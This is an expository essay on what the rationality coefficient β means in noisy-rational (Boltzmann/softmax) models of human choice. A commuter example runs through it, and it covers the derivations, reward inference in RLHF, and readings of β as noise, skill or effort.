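# What the Rationality Coefficient in Noisy-Rational Models of Human Choice Represents

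## The noisy-rational choice model and its coefficient

The noisy-rational model is a mathematical model of choice in which people choose better options more often than worse ones, but not always. Economists use it to forecast demand, psychologists to describe judgment, and AI researchers to infer what people want from their behaviour. The model's rationality coefficient, usually written β, sets how closely choices follow value. When β is zero, the person chooses at random, and as β increases, she chooses the best option more reliably. Researchers have interpreted β in quite different ways, including as carelessness, skill, confidence and missing information, and the differences matter to anyone who relies on the model to learn a person's preferences.

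Suppose a commuter can get to work by train or by bus. Over 100 mornings she takes the train on 70 and the bus on 30. An app that books her tickets has to infer her preferences from this record alone. In this example, she is the chooser and the app is the learner. The 70 train mornings suggest that she prefers the train, but the other 30 could have several explanations. She may have boarded the bus by mistake while half asleep, in which case booking the train every day would help her. She may barely care which one she takes. Or she may take the bus whenever it rains because the bus stop has a roof, in which case booking the train every day would leave her wet on those 30 mornings.

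### The choice rule

The model starts from utility, a number for how much the chooser values an option. It makes the probability of each option proportional to exp(β × utility), where exp is the exponential function. Dividing by the sum over all the options on offer makes the probabilities add up to one:

P(option i) = exp(β × uᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(β × uⱼ)

With two options the rule reduces to an S-shaped logistic curve. Write "gap" for the utility of the train minus the utility of the bus. Then

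P(train) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β × gap))

When the gap is zero, both options are equally likely, and β sets how steeply the curve climbs as the gap widens. Statisticians call the two-option version the Bradley-Terry model and the general version softmax or multinomial logit. In *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, Helzner (2026) traces the formula to three origins: R. Duncan Luce's 1959 choice axiom, Daniel McFadden's 1974 derivation from utilities with random disturbances, and the Boltzmann distribution of physics. The model is also commonly called Boltzmann rationality, after the last of these.

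The rule is easiest to read through odds, that is, how many times likelier one option is than another. Divide P(train) by P(bus) and the denominators cancel, which leaves exp(β × gap). Take the natural logarithm, and what remains is a plain product:

log-odds of train over bus = β × gap

The commuter's odds are 70 to 30, or 7/3, and ln(7/3) is about 0.85. So in her case β × gap ≈ 0.85.

Franke and Degen derive several consequences of this formula in *The softmax function*, a tutorial for cognitive scientists. Adding the same amount to every utility doesn't change the choice probabilities, because the differences between utilities stay the same. The odds between two options also don't depend on which other options are available. If the commuter buys a bicycle and rides it on 20 of the next 100 mornings, the model predicts 56 train mornings and 24 bus mornings, which is still 7 to 3. A second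 bus line would be harder for the model to handle, since it would probably draw more riders from the old bus than from the train. Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, note that this independence keeps the modelled choices coherent, but that real people's choices may be less so.

At β = 0 the utilities have no effect and every option is equally probable, so the commuter would split her mornings about evenly among the options however much she preferred the train. As β grows without limit, all the probability moves to the best option, or spreads evenly over several that tie for best. Between these extremes, the best option's probability always rises with β, but a second-best option's probability can rise before it falls, as Helzner proves. If the train has a utility of 1, the bus 0.8 and the bicycle 0, the probability of the bus rises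 from 33% at β = 0 to 37% at β = 1, then falls to 12% at β = 10.

The infinite limit also shows why a learner needs some noise in its model. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that in this limit each choice becomes a hard constraint that the chosen option is worth at least as much as every alternative. From the commuter's 70 train mornings, the learner would infer that she values the train at least as much as the bus, and from her 30 bus mornings it would infer the reverse, so it would have to conclude that she values the two exactly equally. With a finite β, the learner can count the bus mornings as evidence against the train and still conclude that she prefers the train, because she took it more often.

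### Reading a value of β

The coefficient β is the log-odds of choosing the better of two options whose utilities differ by one unit. In Franke and Degen's example, a fitted value of 5 makes the better option about 150 times as likely to be chosen as the other. Doubling β squares the odds, so the commuter's 7 to 3 would become 49 to 9, or about 84 train mornings in 100.

Her record does not determine β, however, because it doesn't show the size of the utility gap. A gap of 1 with a β of 0.85 gives 70 train mornings in 100, but so does a gap of 4 with a β of 0.21, or a gap of 0.25 with a β of 3.4. The second combination would describe someone who much prefers the train but chooses erratically, and the third someone who is nearly indifferent but chooses with care. These descriptions assume that a unit of utility means the same thing in each case, which is open to dispute. Helzner stresses that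 choices provide information about β only through its product with the utility gap.

From 100 mornings, the learner knows even the product only roughly. If the mornings are independent, a 95% interval runs from about 0.4 to 1.3. Ten thousand mornings at the same ratio would put the estimate very close to 0.85, but the learner still could not split the product into its factors. According to Kaufmann and colleagues, estimating β takes a calibration task, in which the chooser pursues a reward that the learner already knows. A further problem would arise if the commuter had taken the train on all 100 mornings, because every increase in β would improve the fit and no finite value would fit best. Helzner handles such cases by starting from prior assumptions about which values are plausible.

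### Comparisons and demonstrations

AI researchers usually speak of reward rather than utility. A reward function assigns a number to a course of behaviour, such as a robot's path across a room or a chatbot's reply, and the learner tries to infer the function people have in mind. Jeon and colleagues treat many kinds of human behaviour as choices under the same rule, including switching a robot off rather than letting it continue.

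In the simplest case, a person compares two courses of behaviour and tries to pick the better one. The two-option rule applies directly, with the difference in reward as the gap. Developers collect such comparisons to train language models, a method known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (Horter, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes the logistic formula as the standard model in RLHF, with β typically a fixed constant.

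In a demonstration, the person performs the task herself, and her options are all the ways she could have performed it. One demonstration by the commuter is a complete journey from door to desk, and the sum in the denominator runs over every journey she might have made. *Boltzmann State-Dependent Rationality* (2024) applies the rule to whole courses of behaviour like this. Alternatively, the learner can break the journey into steps and apply the rule at each one. The immediate reward of a step is then a poor guide, because a step like waiting on a cold platform is worthwhile only for the train it lets her catch. The learner therefore scores each action by its Q-value, the total reward the chooser can expect if she takes that action now and acts as well as possible afterwards. Both versions run from uniform choice at β = 0 to optimal choice at infinity, but they differ in between, so a β of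 2 need not mean the same amount of randomness in both.

The learner infers preferences by applying Bayes' theorem to the choice rule, favouring the utilities that make the observed choices most probable. Whatever β represents, its assumed value determines how much each choice counts as evidence. Suppose the learner considers two equally likely possibilities, that the train is better for the commuter by one unit of utility or that the bus is, and then sees her take the train once. If it assumes a β of 0.85, its probability that she prefers the train rises from 50% to 70%. With a β of 3 the probability rises to 95%, and with a β of 0 it stays at 50%.

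A poorly chosen β can therefore harm reward inference. Kaufmann and colleagues note that the usual form of the model amounts to setting β to 1. *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards* (2022) compares that default with a fitted value on simulated choices, and proves that setting β too high can do more harm than setting it too low. If the person always chooses optimally, her true reward function remains among the best-fitting ones at any assumed β, but if she makes a suboptimal choice, its likelihood falls exponentially as the assumed β rises.

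The coefficient's name and symbol vary. Franke and Degen write it as α and call it the optimality parameter. Helzner also writes α, but calls it sensitivity and uses β for something else. Game theorists write it as λ in quantal response equilibrium, a model of strategic play. Many authors call it the inverse temperature, after its counterpart in physics. Some use the temperature itself, so larger values mean more random choices. In *Boundedly Rational Meta-Learning in Sequential Consumer Choice* (2026), a paper on how travellers choose airlines, a traveller with a temperature τ near zero always takes the best airline, while one with a very large τ picks at random.

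### When the coefficient has to represent something

What β represents is a serious question only for models whose parts are supposed to describe something real, such as how much a person values an outcome. Franke and Degen call these models internally meaningful and distinguish them from input-output models. Both kinds have to predict well, but the internal quantities of an input-output model don't have to correspond to anything. Its utilities are whatever numbers produce the right predictions, so a second adjustable multiplier would be redundant, and modellers fix β at 1.

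Transport planning shows the first attitude. McFadden used choice models to predict demand for the Bay Area Rapid Transit system before it was built, as the Stanford teaching material *Human Preference Models* recounts. A bus company deciding how many seats to run can likewise use the commuter's 0.85 without asking how it divides into β and gap. The app that books her tickets does have to ask, because it acts on what it infers she wants. Reward learning for chatbots belongs with the second kind of model, although its fixed β and freely fitted scores make it look like the first. Developers train a system to earn high scores on the understanding that those scores track what people value.

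Researchers who do interpret the coefficient rarely argue for one interpretation over another. Jeon and colleagues say that it models "how rational the human is"; for Kaufmann and colleagues it reflects the precision of the person giving feedback. There are at least five distinct readings in circulation, and each makes something different of the 30 bus mornings:

- The coefficient measures random noise in the chooser's thinking, so that on those mornings the bus merely looked better to her than it was.
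- It measures skill or effort, which *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) expresses as the energy an agent can spend on investigating its actions, and on those mornings she did not look into the matter far enough.
- It measures confidence, either the chooser's, as in *A Noise-Robust Elicit-to-Optimize Framework for Distortion Riskmetrics via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), where a person with a large β acts "with more confidence", or the learner's confidence in her choices as evidence.
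- It sets the unit of utility and describes nothing in her head, so that the bus mornings show only that the train is slightly better for her.
- It measures how much the learner's model leaves out, in line with the *Glossary* of a Stanford textbook on learning from preferences, which describes the random part of utility as "capturing unobserved factors", and on those mornings it was raining.

All five readings fit the formula and give the same predicted probabilities for the commuter. They differ first on whether choices can be used to separate noise from weak preference at all. The noise reading requires that the two be separable, at least with further evidence. Otherwise, calling someone a noisy chooser would mean only that her utility gaps are small. On the unit-of-utility reading, noise and weak preference are two descriptions of the same fact.

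The readings also differ on whether β is stable. If it is a trait of the person, a value estimated from one task should apply to the next. If it depends on fatigue, difficulty or missing information, it should change when they do. Horter and colleagues cite earlier work that lets β vary with a person's expertise, the type of feedback and the difficulty of the question.

The readings also differ on whether inconsistent choices are mistakes. On the noise and effort readings, the bus mornings are errors, and the commuter would presumably want the app to correct them. If she is close to indifferent, they leave her almost no worse off. On the omitted-feature reading, all 30 could have been the right choice because of the rain.

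## The coefficient as random noise in the chooser's thinking

On the noise reading, the commuter's fixed preferences slightly favour the train over the bus, but her judgement of the two varies from day to day. The smaller β is, the more her judgement varies.

The idea goes back to the American psychologist L. L. Thurstone. *Conjoint Preference Elicitation Methods in the Broader Context of Random Utility Theory* (Hensher, Louviere and Swait, 1999) credits him with proposing random utility theory in 1927 to model choices between pairs of stimuli. Thurstone wanted to explain how people compare things like the heaviness of two weights or the seriousness of two crimes. He supposed that each item produces an impression whose strength varies from one occasion to the next around a fixed average, and that people pick whichever item makes the stronger impression at the time. They rarely pick the item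 with the lower average when the averages are far apart, but often do when they are close. Thurstone could therefore use how often people picked each item to work out the distance between the averages, relative to the size of the fluctuations.

### From fluctuating judgements to the choice rule

Thurstone's fluctuations followed the normal distribution, or bell curve. Franke and Degen instead use the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided curve, to get exactly the noisy-rational rule. With a scale of 1/β, the probability that a Gumbel error falls below x is exp(−exp(−βx)).

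Each morning, the commuter's mind adds a fresh, independent error to the utility of each option, and she picks the option with the highest total. The probability that option j's total falls below some level t is exp(−exp(−β(t − uⱼ))). Write wⱼ for exp(β × uⱼ) and z for exp(−βt), and this becomes

P(total of j is below t) = exp(−wⱼz)

For option i to win with a total of t, its own total has to land at t and all the others have to fall below it. The probability density of the former is βwᵢz × exp(−wᵢz). Multiplying by exp(−wⱼz) for each of the other options gives βwᵢz × exp(−Wz), where W is the sum of all the w's, including wᵢ. It remains to add this up over every possible t. Because z shrinks at the rate βz as t rises, the integral over t turns into a simpler one over z:

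P(option i wins) = wᵢ × ∫₀^∞ exp(−Wz) dz = wᵢ / W

Since wᵢ stands for exp(β × uᵢ), this is the choice rule.

In this derivation, β determines the size of the random errors. Each error has a variance of π²/(6β²), so doubling β halves the standard deviation. At β = 1, the variance is about 1.64 and the standard deviation about 1.28. The choice between train and bus depends on the difference between two such errors, which has twice the variance and a standard deviation of about 1.81. If the commuter's β is 1, her 70 train mornings imply a utility gap of 0.85, so the day-to-day fluctuation is about twice as large as the train's real advantage.

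If the chooser's errors really followed a Gumbel distribution, they would be oddly lopsided. At β = 1, the probability of an error above +3 is about 5%, while the probability of one below −3 is about two in a billion. The commuter would now and then greatly overrate an option but practically never underrate one by as much. In a choice between two options this lopsidedness cancels out, because only the difference between the errors matters. Franke and Degen accept that the derivation assumes a rather specific kind of error, and they advise anyone who knows more about the actual noise to model it directly.

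### Whether people vary when nothing else does

If β measures noise in the chooser's thinking, the same person facing the same options in the same circumstances should still sometimes choose differently. Suppose a commuter takes the train on 70 of 100 mornings and the bus on the other 30. If independent noise each morning is the only cause of this variation, two otherwise identical mornings will end in different choices 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 42% of the time. If the commuter instead takes the bus whenever it rains and the train otherwise, two mornings with the same weather will always end in the same choice.

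Gambles are useful for studying this variation because the experimenter can state every payoff and probability in numbers. Sanborn, Zhu and colleagues (2025) review several such experiments in *Noise in Cognition*. When two gambles had similar expected values, people reversed their earlier choice on about 25% of repeated trials. Some of these reversals reflected a gradual drift towards safer gambles, but more than 14% of repeated choices were still inconsistent in an analysis that allowed for the drift. In another experiment, there was substantial inconsistency even between the 11th and 12th repetitions. People were also less predictable when they had to keep something else in mind, as one would expect if the variation comes from the effort of working out the answer.

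Choices between slot machines give a more precise estimate. In *Separating random and deterministic sources of computational noise in explore-exploit decisions*, Wang and Wilson (2026) had 65 people play games on pairs of machines with different average payouts. In each game, participants made four plays on machines the experimenters picked, saw the payouts, and then chose freely, either once or six times. Several minutes later, the same four plays and payouts were repeated unannounced. If participants' first free choice depended only on what they had seen, it would always be the same in both games. If the variation were pure noise, the two choices would differ at the rate the formula above gives. The actual rate was between zero and that prediction. Wang and Wilson estimate that what participants saw accounts for at least 14% of the variability, which leaves at most 86% as random.

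The remaining 86% could still contain a pattern that their model was too simple to capture. Luo, Xiong and colleagues (2026), in *Random Exploration is Random*, looked for one with flexible neural networks, using data from 1,392 people and more than 1.27 million trials of the same kind of game. People's choices vary more in this game when they have more plays left, and so more to gain from exploring, which suggests that some of the variation may be deliberate. The networks predicted choices better than the conventional model did, but choices made with many plays left were still consistently harder to predict than those made with few.

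None of these experiments repeats the circumstances exactly. A participant may be hungrier the second time, or still thinking about the previous game, and Wang and Wilson acknowledge that their 86% may include causes like these. The noise reading allows for such causes, as long as the fluctuations they produce are unrelated to how good the options are. If hunger makes the commuter misjudge how long the bus will take, that is noise in her thinking. But if she takes the bus when hungry because there is a bakery at the stop, her hunger has changed what the bus is worth to her. Hensher and colleagues go further and hold that choices would look random to an analyst "even if consumers themselves are perfectly deterministic", but the reversals on repeated gambles are hard to explain without some variation in the people.

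The result that is hardest to explain under this reading, as the derivation states it, also comes from those gambles. Sanborn and colleagues describe a pair in which one gamble offers a 15% chance of £30 and a 10% chance of £10, and the other a 10% chance of £30 and a 15% chance of £10. The first is better for anyone who prefers more money to less. Its expected value is only £1 higher, yet in two experiments with pairs of this kind people were inconsistent on 2.4% and 5.5% of trials. Independent errors on each option's utility can't easily explain this, because they should cause as many reversals here as between any other two gambles with the same utility gap.

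One explanation Sanborn and colleagues favour is that the noise affects how people turn payoffs into utilities. A person may care more about a big prize on one occasion and more about the chance of winning anything on another, but she wouldn't prefer the plainly worse gamble on either. This explanation still places the noise in her thinking, but her utilities are no longer fixed. If the commuter minds waiting more on some mornings than on others, the train may not have been better for her on the mornings she took the bus.

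### Where the noise enters

Noise could affect the commuter's choice at three stages. She could misjudge the options, for instance by misreading the departure board. She could see everything correctly but combine it badly when working out which journey is better, or learn the wrong lesson from past journeys. Or she could reach the right conclusion and then tap the wrong button. An observer who sees only one kind of choice can't tell these errors apart. Researchers often fit β by assuming that the noise enters at the last stage, when the person selects an action.

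*Computational Precision of Mental Inference as Critical Source of Human Choice Suboptimality* (Drugowitsch, Wyart and colleagues, 2016) describes a task designed so that each kind of noise would produce a different pattern in the data. Participants watched a sequence of 2 to 16 "cards", shown at about three a second, each with a striped pattern at some tilt. All the cards in a sequence came from one deck, and participants had to say which of two or three decks it was. Each deck had its own average tilt, but the decks overlapped so much that a single card revealed little. The ideal method is to add up the evidence from every card and pick the deck with the most support.

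Noise in selecting the answer enters once, after the last card, so it should be as large after 2 cards as after 16. Noise in weighing the evidence enters with every card, so its variance should grow with the number of cards. The variability of people's choices increased almost in proportion to that number, which rules out selection as the main source of the noise.

Noise in seeing the tilts would also build up from card to card. But for poor eyesight to explain the errors, participants would have needed a tilt difference of about 19 degrees to tell two patterns apart when there were two decks, and about 23 degrees when there were three, although the patterns were the same. In a second experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues sometimes asked about the last card alone, and found that participants could distinguish tilts only 2.4 degrees apart. They then fitted a model with noise at all three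 stages:

| Share of choice variability | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing the cards | 5.8% | 1.1% |
| Weighing and combining the evidence | 88.7% | 96.1% |
| Selecting the answer | 5.5% | 3.2% |

People may not be aware of this kind of noise. In *Human noise blindness drives suboptimal cognitive inference*, Herce Castañón, Moran and colleagues (2019) asked observers in six experiments to judge the average tilt of an array of patterns. They argue that people allow for noise in what they see but are blind to the noise they add when combining that information.

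But some of the imprecision was systematic. In a third experiment, Drugowitsch and colleagues showed each sequence more than once without telling the participants. A person who always makes the same mistake will repeat her answer, while random noise will sometimes change it. About two-thirds of the departure from ideal choice was random, and the rest was systematic error, such as giving too much weight to the most recent cards. *Imperfect Bayesian inference in visual perception* similarly recommends testing separately for the use of a wrong strategy and the imprecise execution of any strategy, right or wrong.

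The result may not fully carry over to a commuter's decision. The cards came quickly and every trial had a correct answer, whereas a commuter can spend all evening comparing two journeys she knows well. Drugowitsch and colleagues suggest that the speed of the cards may have overloaded a slow mental process. But noise in reasoning also appears when people learn from experience. Sanborn and colleagues describe a task in which the values of the options drifted over time. The model that best matched people's choices had noise in each update of an option's value, and the noise grew with the size of the update. The experimenters traced most choices of the lower-valued option to this noise, and could predict its effects from brain activity and pupil dilation.

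These findings affect any β that a modeller fits as if noise entered only at selection. Suppose each card adds the same noise variance. After 16 cards the variance is eight times as large as after 2, so the standard deviation is about 2.8 times as large. A β fitted to the long sequences, with the total evidence in place of utility, would be about 35% of the β fitted to the short ones, even though the same person made both sets of choices. She would still answer more accurately after 16 cards, because the evidence accumulates faster than the noise. Similarly, an app that estimated the commuter's β from simple trips would probably overestimate it for a journey with three changes.

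Noise in learning causes a different problem because it persists after the choice. According to Sanborn and colleagues, people seem to carry it forward in their estimates of what the options are worth. If the commuter overreacts to one late train, she might take the bus for a week. The noisy-rational model would treat the five bus mornings as five separate pieces of evidence about her preferences, even though a single misjudgement produced all of them.

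A fitted β also reflects systematic errors unless the modeller accounts for them separately. If these errors make up a third of the variance, as in the card task, the β for the random part alone would be about 22% higher than the fitted β, because β is inversely proportional to the standard deviation. So even if the commuter took the bus by mistake every time, the fitted β would not measure random noise alone.

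### Why a good fit does not confirm the mechanism

The choice rule often fits data well, but other kinds of noise would fit almost as well. If the errors are normally distributed, as in Thurstone's model, and the difference between them has a standard deviation of about 1.7/β, the curve for a choice between two options never differs from the logistic curve by more than one percentage point. The app would need roughly a thousand mornings or more at a well-chosen utility gap to tell the two curves apart, and it would have to know the gap exactly. Drugowitsch and colleagues likewise treat their softmax selection rule as indistinguishable from adding normal noise of constant size.

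Researchers can learn more about the shape of the noise from numerical estimates than from choices, because an estimate shows how far off a person was. In the estimates that Sanborn and colleagues review, extreme errors are more common than a normal distribution predicts, and errors close together in time tend to be similar. The second finding conflicts with the derivation's assumption that errors are independent, whichever distribution they come from.

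The formula also has a justification that involves no noise in anyone's mind. Suppose a modeller knows the utilities of the options and the average utility c that a person's choices achieve, but nothing else about how she chooses. Many sets of probabilities fit these facts. The modeller might reasonably prefer the set that assumes the least, and information theory offers a measure of this called entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which is largest when the probabilities are spread most evenly. Maximising it while keeping the average utility at c and the sum of the probabilities at one gives

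ln pᵢ = β × uᵢ + constant

which is the noisy-rational rule again. Here β is simply the number that makes the average come out at c.

Franke and Degen illustrate this with three options worth 0, 0.5 and 1 and an average of 0.75. Choosing them with probabilities of 15%, 20% and 65% would give that average, with an entropy of 0.887. The softmax probabilities with a β of about 1.67, roughly 12%, 27% and 62%, give the same average with an entropy of 0.901, the highest possible. With only two options, maximizing entropy isn't needed to determine the probabilities, because the average utility already fixes them.

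This is a good reason to use the formula when the source of the variation is unknown, provided that the average utility is meaningful and entropy is the right measure of neutrality. But it is not evidence for the noise reading, because it doesn't explain why people's choices vary. If the commuter also rode her bicycle on some mornings, a modeller who knew only the average utility of her journeys would assign the same probabilities whether her choices varied because she sometimes misjudged her options or because it sometimes rained.

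## The coefficient as the chooser's skill or effort

Some people pick routes better than others, and anyone picks better with time to think. β can therefore be read as a measure of skill or of effort. On the skill reading, it measures how well the chooser can tell better options from worse ones, so it should grow with practice. On the effort reading, it measures how much thought she puts into a choice, so it should depend on how much time she has and how much is at stake. Both are attempts to explain the size of the chooser's fluctuations, which the noise reading takes as given.

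### Skill that depends on the question

A single number is a crude measure of skill. The commuter may know the train timetable by heart and almost nothing about buses. Daniels-Koch and Freedman (2022), in *The Expertise Problem*, therefore let β vary with the question as well as the person. They study RLHF with comparisons from many people, whom they call teachers. They define expertise as a teacher's ability to assess a behaviour reliably according to her own underlying preferences. Each teacher has a function β(A, B), which gives a value for every pair that a developer might show her:

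P(she prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(A, B) × gap))

Suppose the commuter's β is 3 when she compares two train journeys and 0.5 when she compares two bus journeys. If one journey in each pair is better for her by one unit, she picks it 95% of the time for trains but only 62% of the time for buses. A developer with several teachers would do well to ask a different one about buses.

Daniels-Koch and Freedman tested this with four simulated teachers, whose β peaked at 1 in the middle of their area of expertise and fell outside it. The teachers' comparisons were used to train a program on two standard control tasks, balancing a pole on a cart and making a two-legged figure walk. When a random teacher answered each question, the average final scores were 396 for balancing and 259 for walking. When the teacher with the highest β answered, the averages were 756 and 890, although the balancing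 scores varied a lot between runs. Some questions were hard for every teacher because they paired behaviours from two different areas. The commuter's choice between a train and a bus could be such a question, even if she had one adviser who was an expert on trains and another who was an expert on buses.

These results show how much a learner could gain if β varied in this way and the learner knew its values. The results aren't evidence that β measures people's expertise, because Daniels-Koch and Freedman set the values themselves. They point out that a learner could not observe these values directly in real people.

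The learner can infer only the product of β and the utility gap from choices, so if β can take any positive value on each question, any gap with the right sign will fit. To treat β as a measure of skill, the learner has to restrict it, for example by using one value for all questions about buses.

### Consistent but mistaken choosers

Suppose the train is better for the commuter by one unit, but she is using an old timetable and overrates the bus by two, so she believes the bus is better by one. With a β of 4, she takes the bus on about 98 mornings in 100. Her neighbour, who has the same needs, an accurate timetable and a β of 0.85, takes the train on about 70 mornings in 100. The commuter has a much higher β than her neighbour but makes the worse choice almost every day.

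This is the main objection to the skill reading: a high β shows that someone is consistent, and people can be consistently wrong. Beliaev and Pedarsani (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning by Estimating Expertise of Demonstrators*, respond by splitting expertise in two. In their model, each demonstrator acts on the true reward plus a personal error, written ε. For a choice between two options, this gives

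log-odds = β × (true gap + error in the perceived gap)

They define the demonstrator's accuracy by the size of the error and her precision by β. The commuter is precise but inaccurate, and her neighbour is the opposite.

What β measures therefore depends on which utilities it multiplies. In a calibration task, the learner is given the true gap of 1 and observes log-odds of −4, so it would give the commuter a β of −4, or zero if it doesn't allow negative values. If it used the gap she perceives, it would give her a β of +4. β measures performance when it multiplies the true utilities, and misconceptions then lower it just as noise does, but it measures only consistency when it multiplies the perceived ones. A learner that has only her choices, and assumes she knows what is good for her, would infer that she strongly prefers the bus.

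Beliaev and Pedarsani try to avoid this mistake by comparing people. Their method fits one reward function shared by all demonstrators, plus an error and a β for each of them. Each fitting step adjusts the shared reward to reduce the mismatch between predicted and actual behaviour, giving more weight to demonstrators with a higher β. This weighting makes sense when the alternative is to trust erratic people, but the commuter with the old timetable would also get a lot of weight until her error accounted for her behaviour.

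The choices alone don't determine how much of the behaviour comes from shared reward and how much from personal error. If the learner raises the reward of the bus by one unit and lowers everyone's error about the bus by one unit, all its predictions stay the same. Beliaev and Pedarsani acknowledge that the true reward is only one of many that fit equally well. They penalize large personal errors, which amounts to assuming that people's errors differ and that whatever their behaviour has in common reflects the true reward. If everyone in town overrated the bus because they used the same outdated timetable, the learner would conclude that the bus really was better.

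In simulations on a small grid, where the true reward was known, their method did 30.3% better on average than a standard one that treats all the demonstrations as coming from a single expert. It helped most when the demonstrators were precise but inaccurate, each with her own errors. In a test on the video game *Space Invaders*, they added recordings of human players to those of an expert program. The score rose from 768 to 910, while a similar method without the extra parameters stayed at about 755. But the human recordings also had different colours and a different frame rate, so the test shows that the method can use mismatched data but doesn't necessarily show that it measured the players' skill.

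A defender of the skill reading can accept the split and claim only that β measures precision, which is much narrower than claiming that it measures how well someone chooses. Precision would still be useful to the commuter. If she got a new timetable and kept her β of 4, she would take the train on 98 mornings in 100, while her neighbour, who already has accurate information, would still take it on only 70.

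### A chooser who is still learning

A person can get better at choosing while her β stays the same, even though practice should raise β if β is skill. In one model from *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi et al., 2026), the chooser doesn't know the rewards at first and improves her estimates over time. At each step she follows the noisy-rational rule with a fixed β, applied to her current estimates.

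Suppose the commuter has just moved to town. The train is better for her by one unit, but she doesn't know it yet. Her β stays at 2 throughout. The last column shows the β a learner would infer if it assumed she had known the true gap all along.

| Time in town | Gap she perceives | Mornings by train | β the learner would infer |
|---|---|---|---|
| First week | 0 | 50% | 0 |
| Third month | 0.5 | 73% | 1 |
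| Second year | 1 | 88% | 2 |

This learner mistakes her growing knowledge of the trains for growing rationality. Abdel Sadek and colleagues stress that Boltzmann rationality is "not itself a model of learning or exploration", and that it captures an inability to optimize the true reward. Practice could also raise her β, but to show this, an observer has to rule out better knowledge as the explanation.

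The learner can still recover her preferences eventually. Abdel Sadek and colleagues assume that the errors in her estimates shrink fast enough for their average over time to approach zero. The learner counts how often she has chosen each option and inverts the choice rule, so that

estimated gap = ln(train mornings / bus mornings) / β

Her early mornings distort the ratio, but their share of the record shrinks over time. If the total of her own errors grows no faster than the square root of the number of mornings, the learner's total error grows only slightly faster than that square root, so its average error also tends to zero. This works only if the learner is given the correct β. If it used a β of 4 when the true value was 2, its estimate of the gap would settle at 0.5 instead of the true 1, however many mornings it observed.

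They also consider a chooser who does almost as well as possible in the long run, but whose remaining mistakes follow no rule. From her choices, the learner can generally find out only which option is best for her. If she always takes the train, it may be far better for her than the bus or no better at all. So a perfectly skilled chooser would reveal less about the strength of her preferences than one whose mistakes depend on the utility gap.

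Abdel Sadek and colleagues also point out a weakness in their model. A person would have to know the exact value of every option to make mistakes in exactly the proportions the rule requires. Someone with limited time or ability often can't work these values out, or doesn't think it worth the trouble.

### Effort as a price on information

*Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* (Ortega and Braun, 2012) is an example of the effort reading. It starts with a person's default, the probabilities with which she would choose each option without thinking. By thinking, she can shift her choices towards better options, but the further she moves from the default, the more effort it takes.

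Ortega and Braun assume that the cost of narrowing down the possibilities depends only on how probable the remaining ones were, is higher if they were less probable, and is the same whether the chooser narrows them down in one step or in several. Only a logarithm satisfies all three assumptions, so the cost of settling on something that had probability p is −(1/β) × ln p. For example, the cost of going from eight equally likely journeys to one is three times that of going from two to one, because it takes three halvings. Ortega and Braun motivate this with physics, where putting a device into a known state takes work in proportion to the information involved, at a rate that depends on the device.

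Write p₀ for the default probabilities and p for the final ones. The chooser then maximizes

Σ pᵢuᵢ − (1/β) × Σ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ)

The first sum is her expected utility, and the second, known as relative entropy, measures how far she has moved from her default. Shifting a little probability onto option i brings her uᵢ and costs her (1/β) × (ln(pᵢ / p₀ᵢ) + 1). At the best set of probabilities, the difference between the two is the same for every option, since otherwise she could do better by shifting probability from one option to another. It follows that ln pᵢ = ln p₀ᵢ + βuᵢ + a constant, or

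P(option i) = p₀ᵢ × exp(βuᵢ) / Σⱼ p₀ⱼ × exp(βuⱼ)

On this account, 1/β is the utility the chooser gives up for each unit of information. If she gives up none, β is infinite and she always picks the best option. If she would have to give up so much that no information is worth having, β is zero and she follows her default, which need not be uniform. When the default is uniform, the p₀ terms cancel and the formula becomes the ordinary noisy-rational rule. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* relies on this special case when it describes an agent that starts out indifferent to its actions. The mathematics resembles the maximum-entropy derivation in the previous section, but relative entropy here measures the information that the chooser gives up utility to get, whereas entropy in that derivation measured how little the modeller assumed.

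### The commuter's habit

A default changes what the learner should infer. Taking the logarithm of the odds gives

log-odds = log-odds of the default + β × gap

Suppose the commuter would take the train on 60% of mornings without thinking. That habit contributes ln(60/40) ≈ 0.41 to her log-odds of taking the train. Her record of 70 train mornings and 30 bus mornings has log-odds of 0.85, which leaves 0.44 for β times the utility gap. A learner that assumed a uniform default would attribute all 0.85 to her preference and, with the same β, estimate a gap almost twice as large as the real one.

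A stronger habit could reverse the conclusion. With a 70% train habit, her record would show no preference. With an 80% train habit, it would leave −0.54, which means she prefers the bus and thinks just enough to take it more often than she would from habit alone. The learner might be able to observe her habit on mornings when she has no time to think, because her β would be near zero and only the habit would determine her choices.

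The bus mornings also look different if the effort of thinking reduces her utility. With a gap of 1 and a β of 0.44, moving from 60 to 70 train mornings in 100 gains her an average of 0.10 units of utility per morning, and the effort takes away 0.05. Taking the train every morning would gain her 0.40, but the effort would take away 1.16. She would be better off on the train on each of the 30 bus mornings, but not by enough to justify the effort of making sure she always chose it.

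Habits can involve whole routines. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a taxi driver who knows the way to a workplace just past the destination, so he drives there first and then doubles back. A learner that assumed he had considered every street equally might infer that he enjoys the streets on the detour. To address this, the paper proposes applying the choice rule to whole routines as well as to single steps.

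### Time, stakes and repeated choices

If the commuter oversleeps and the time pressure doubles the penalty on thinking, the formula predicts that her β will fall from 0.44 to 0.22 and her probability of taking the train from 70% to 65%.

Its prediction about stakes depends on whether she can process more information by making more effort or has a fixed capacity. Suppose her employer introduces a bonus for punctuality, which doubles the gap. If each bit of information still takes the same effort, β stays the same, and she takes the train on 78% of mornings because thinking now gains her more. But Ortega and Braun note that the same formula describes someone with a fixed capacity for processing information. Such a person would already be thinking as hard as she could, so she would still take the train on 70% of mornings. Since the gap has doubled, her β must have halved. Neither version implies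 that higher stakes raise β, though in the first, a learner that didn't know about the bonus would wrongly infer that β had risen.

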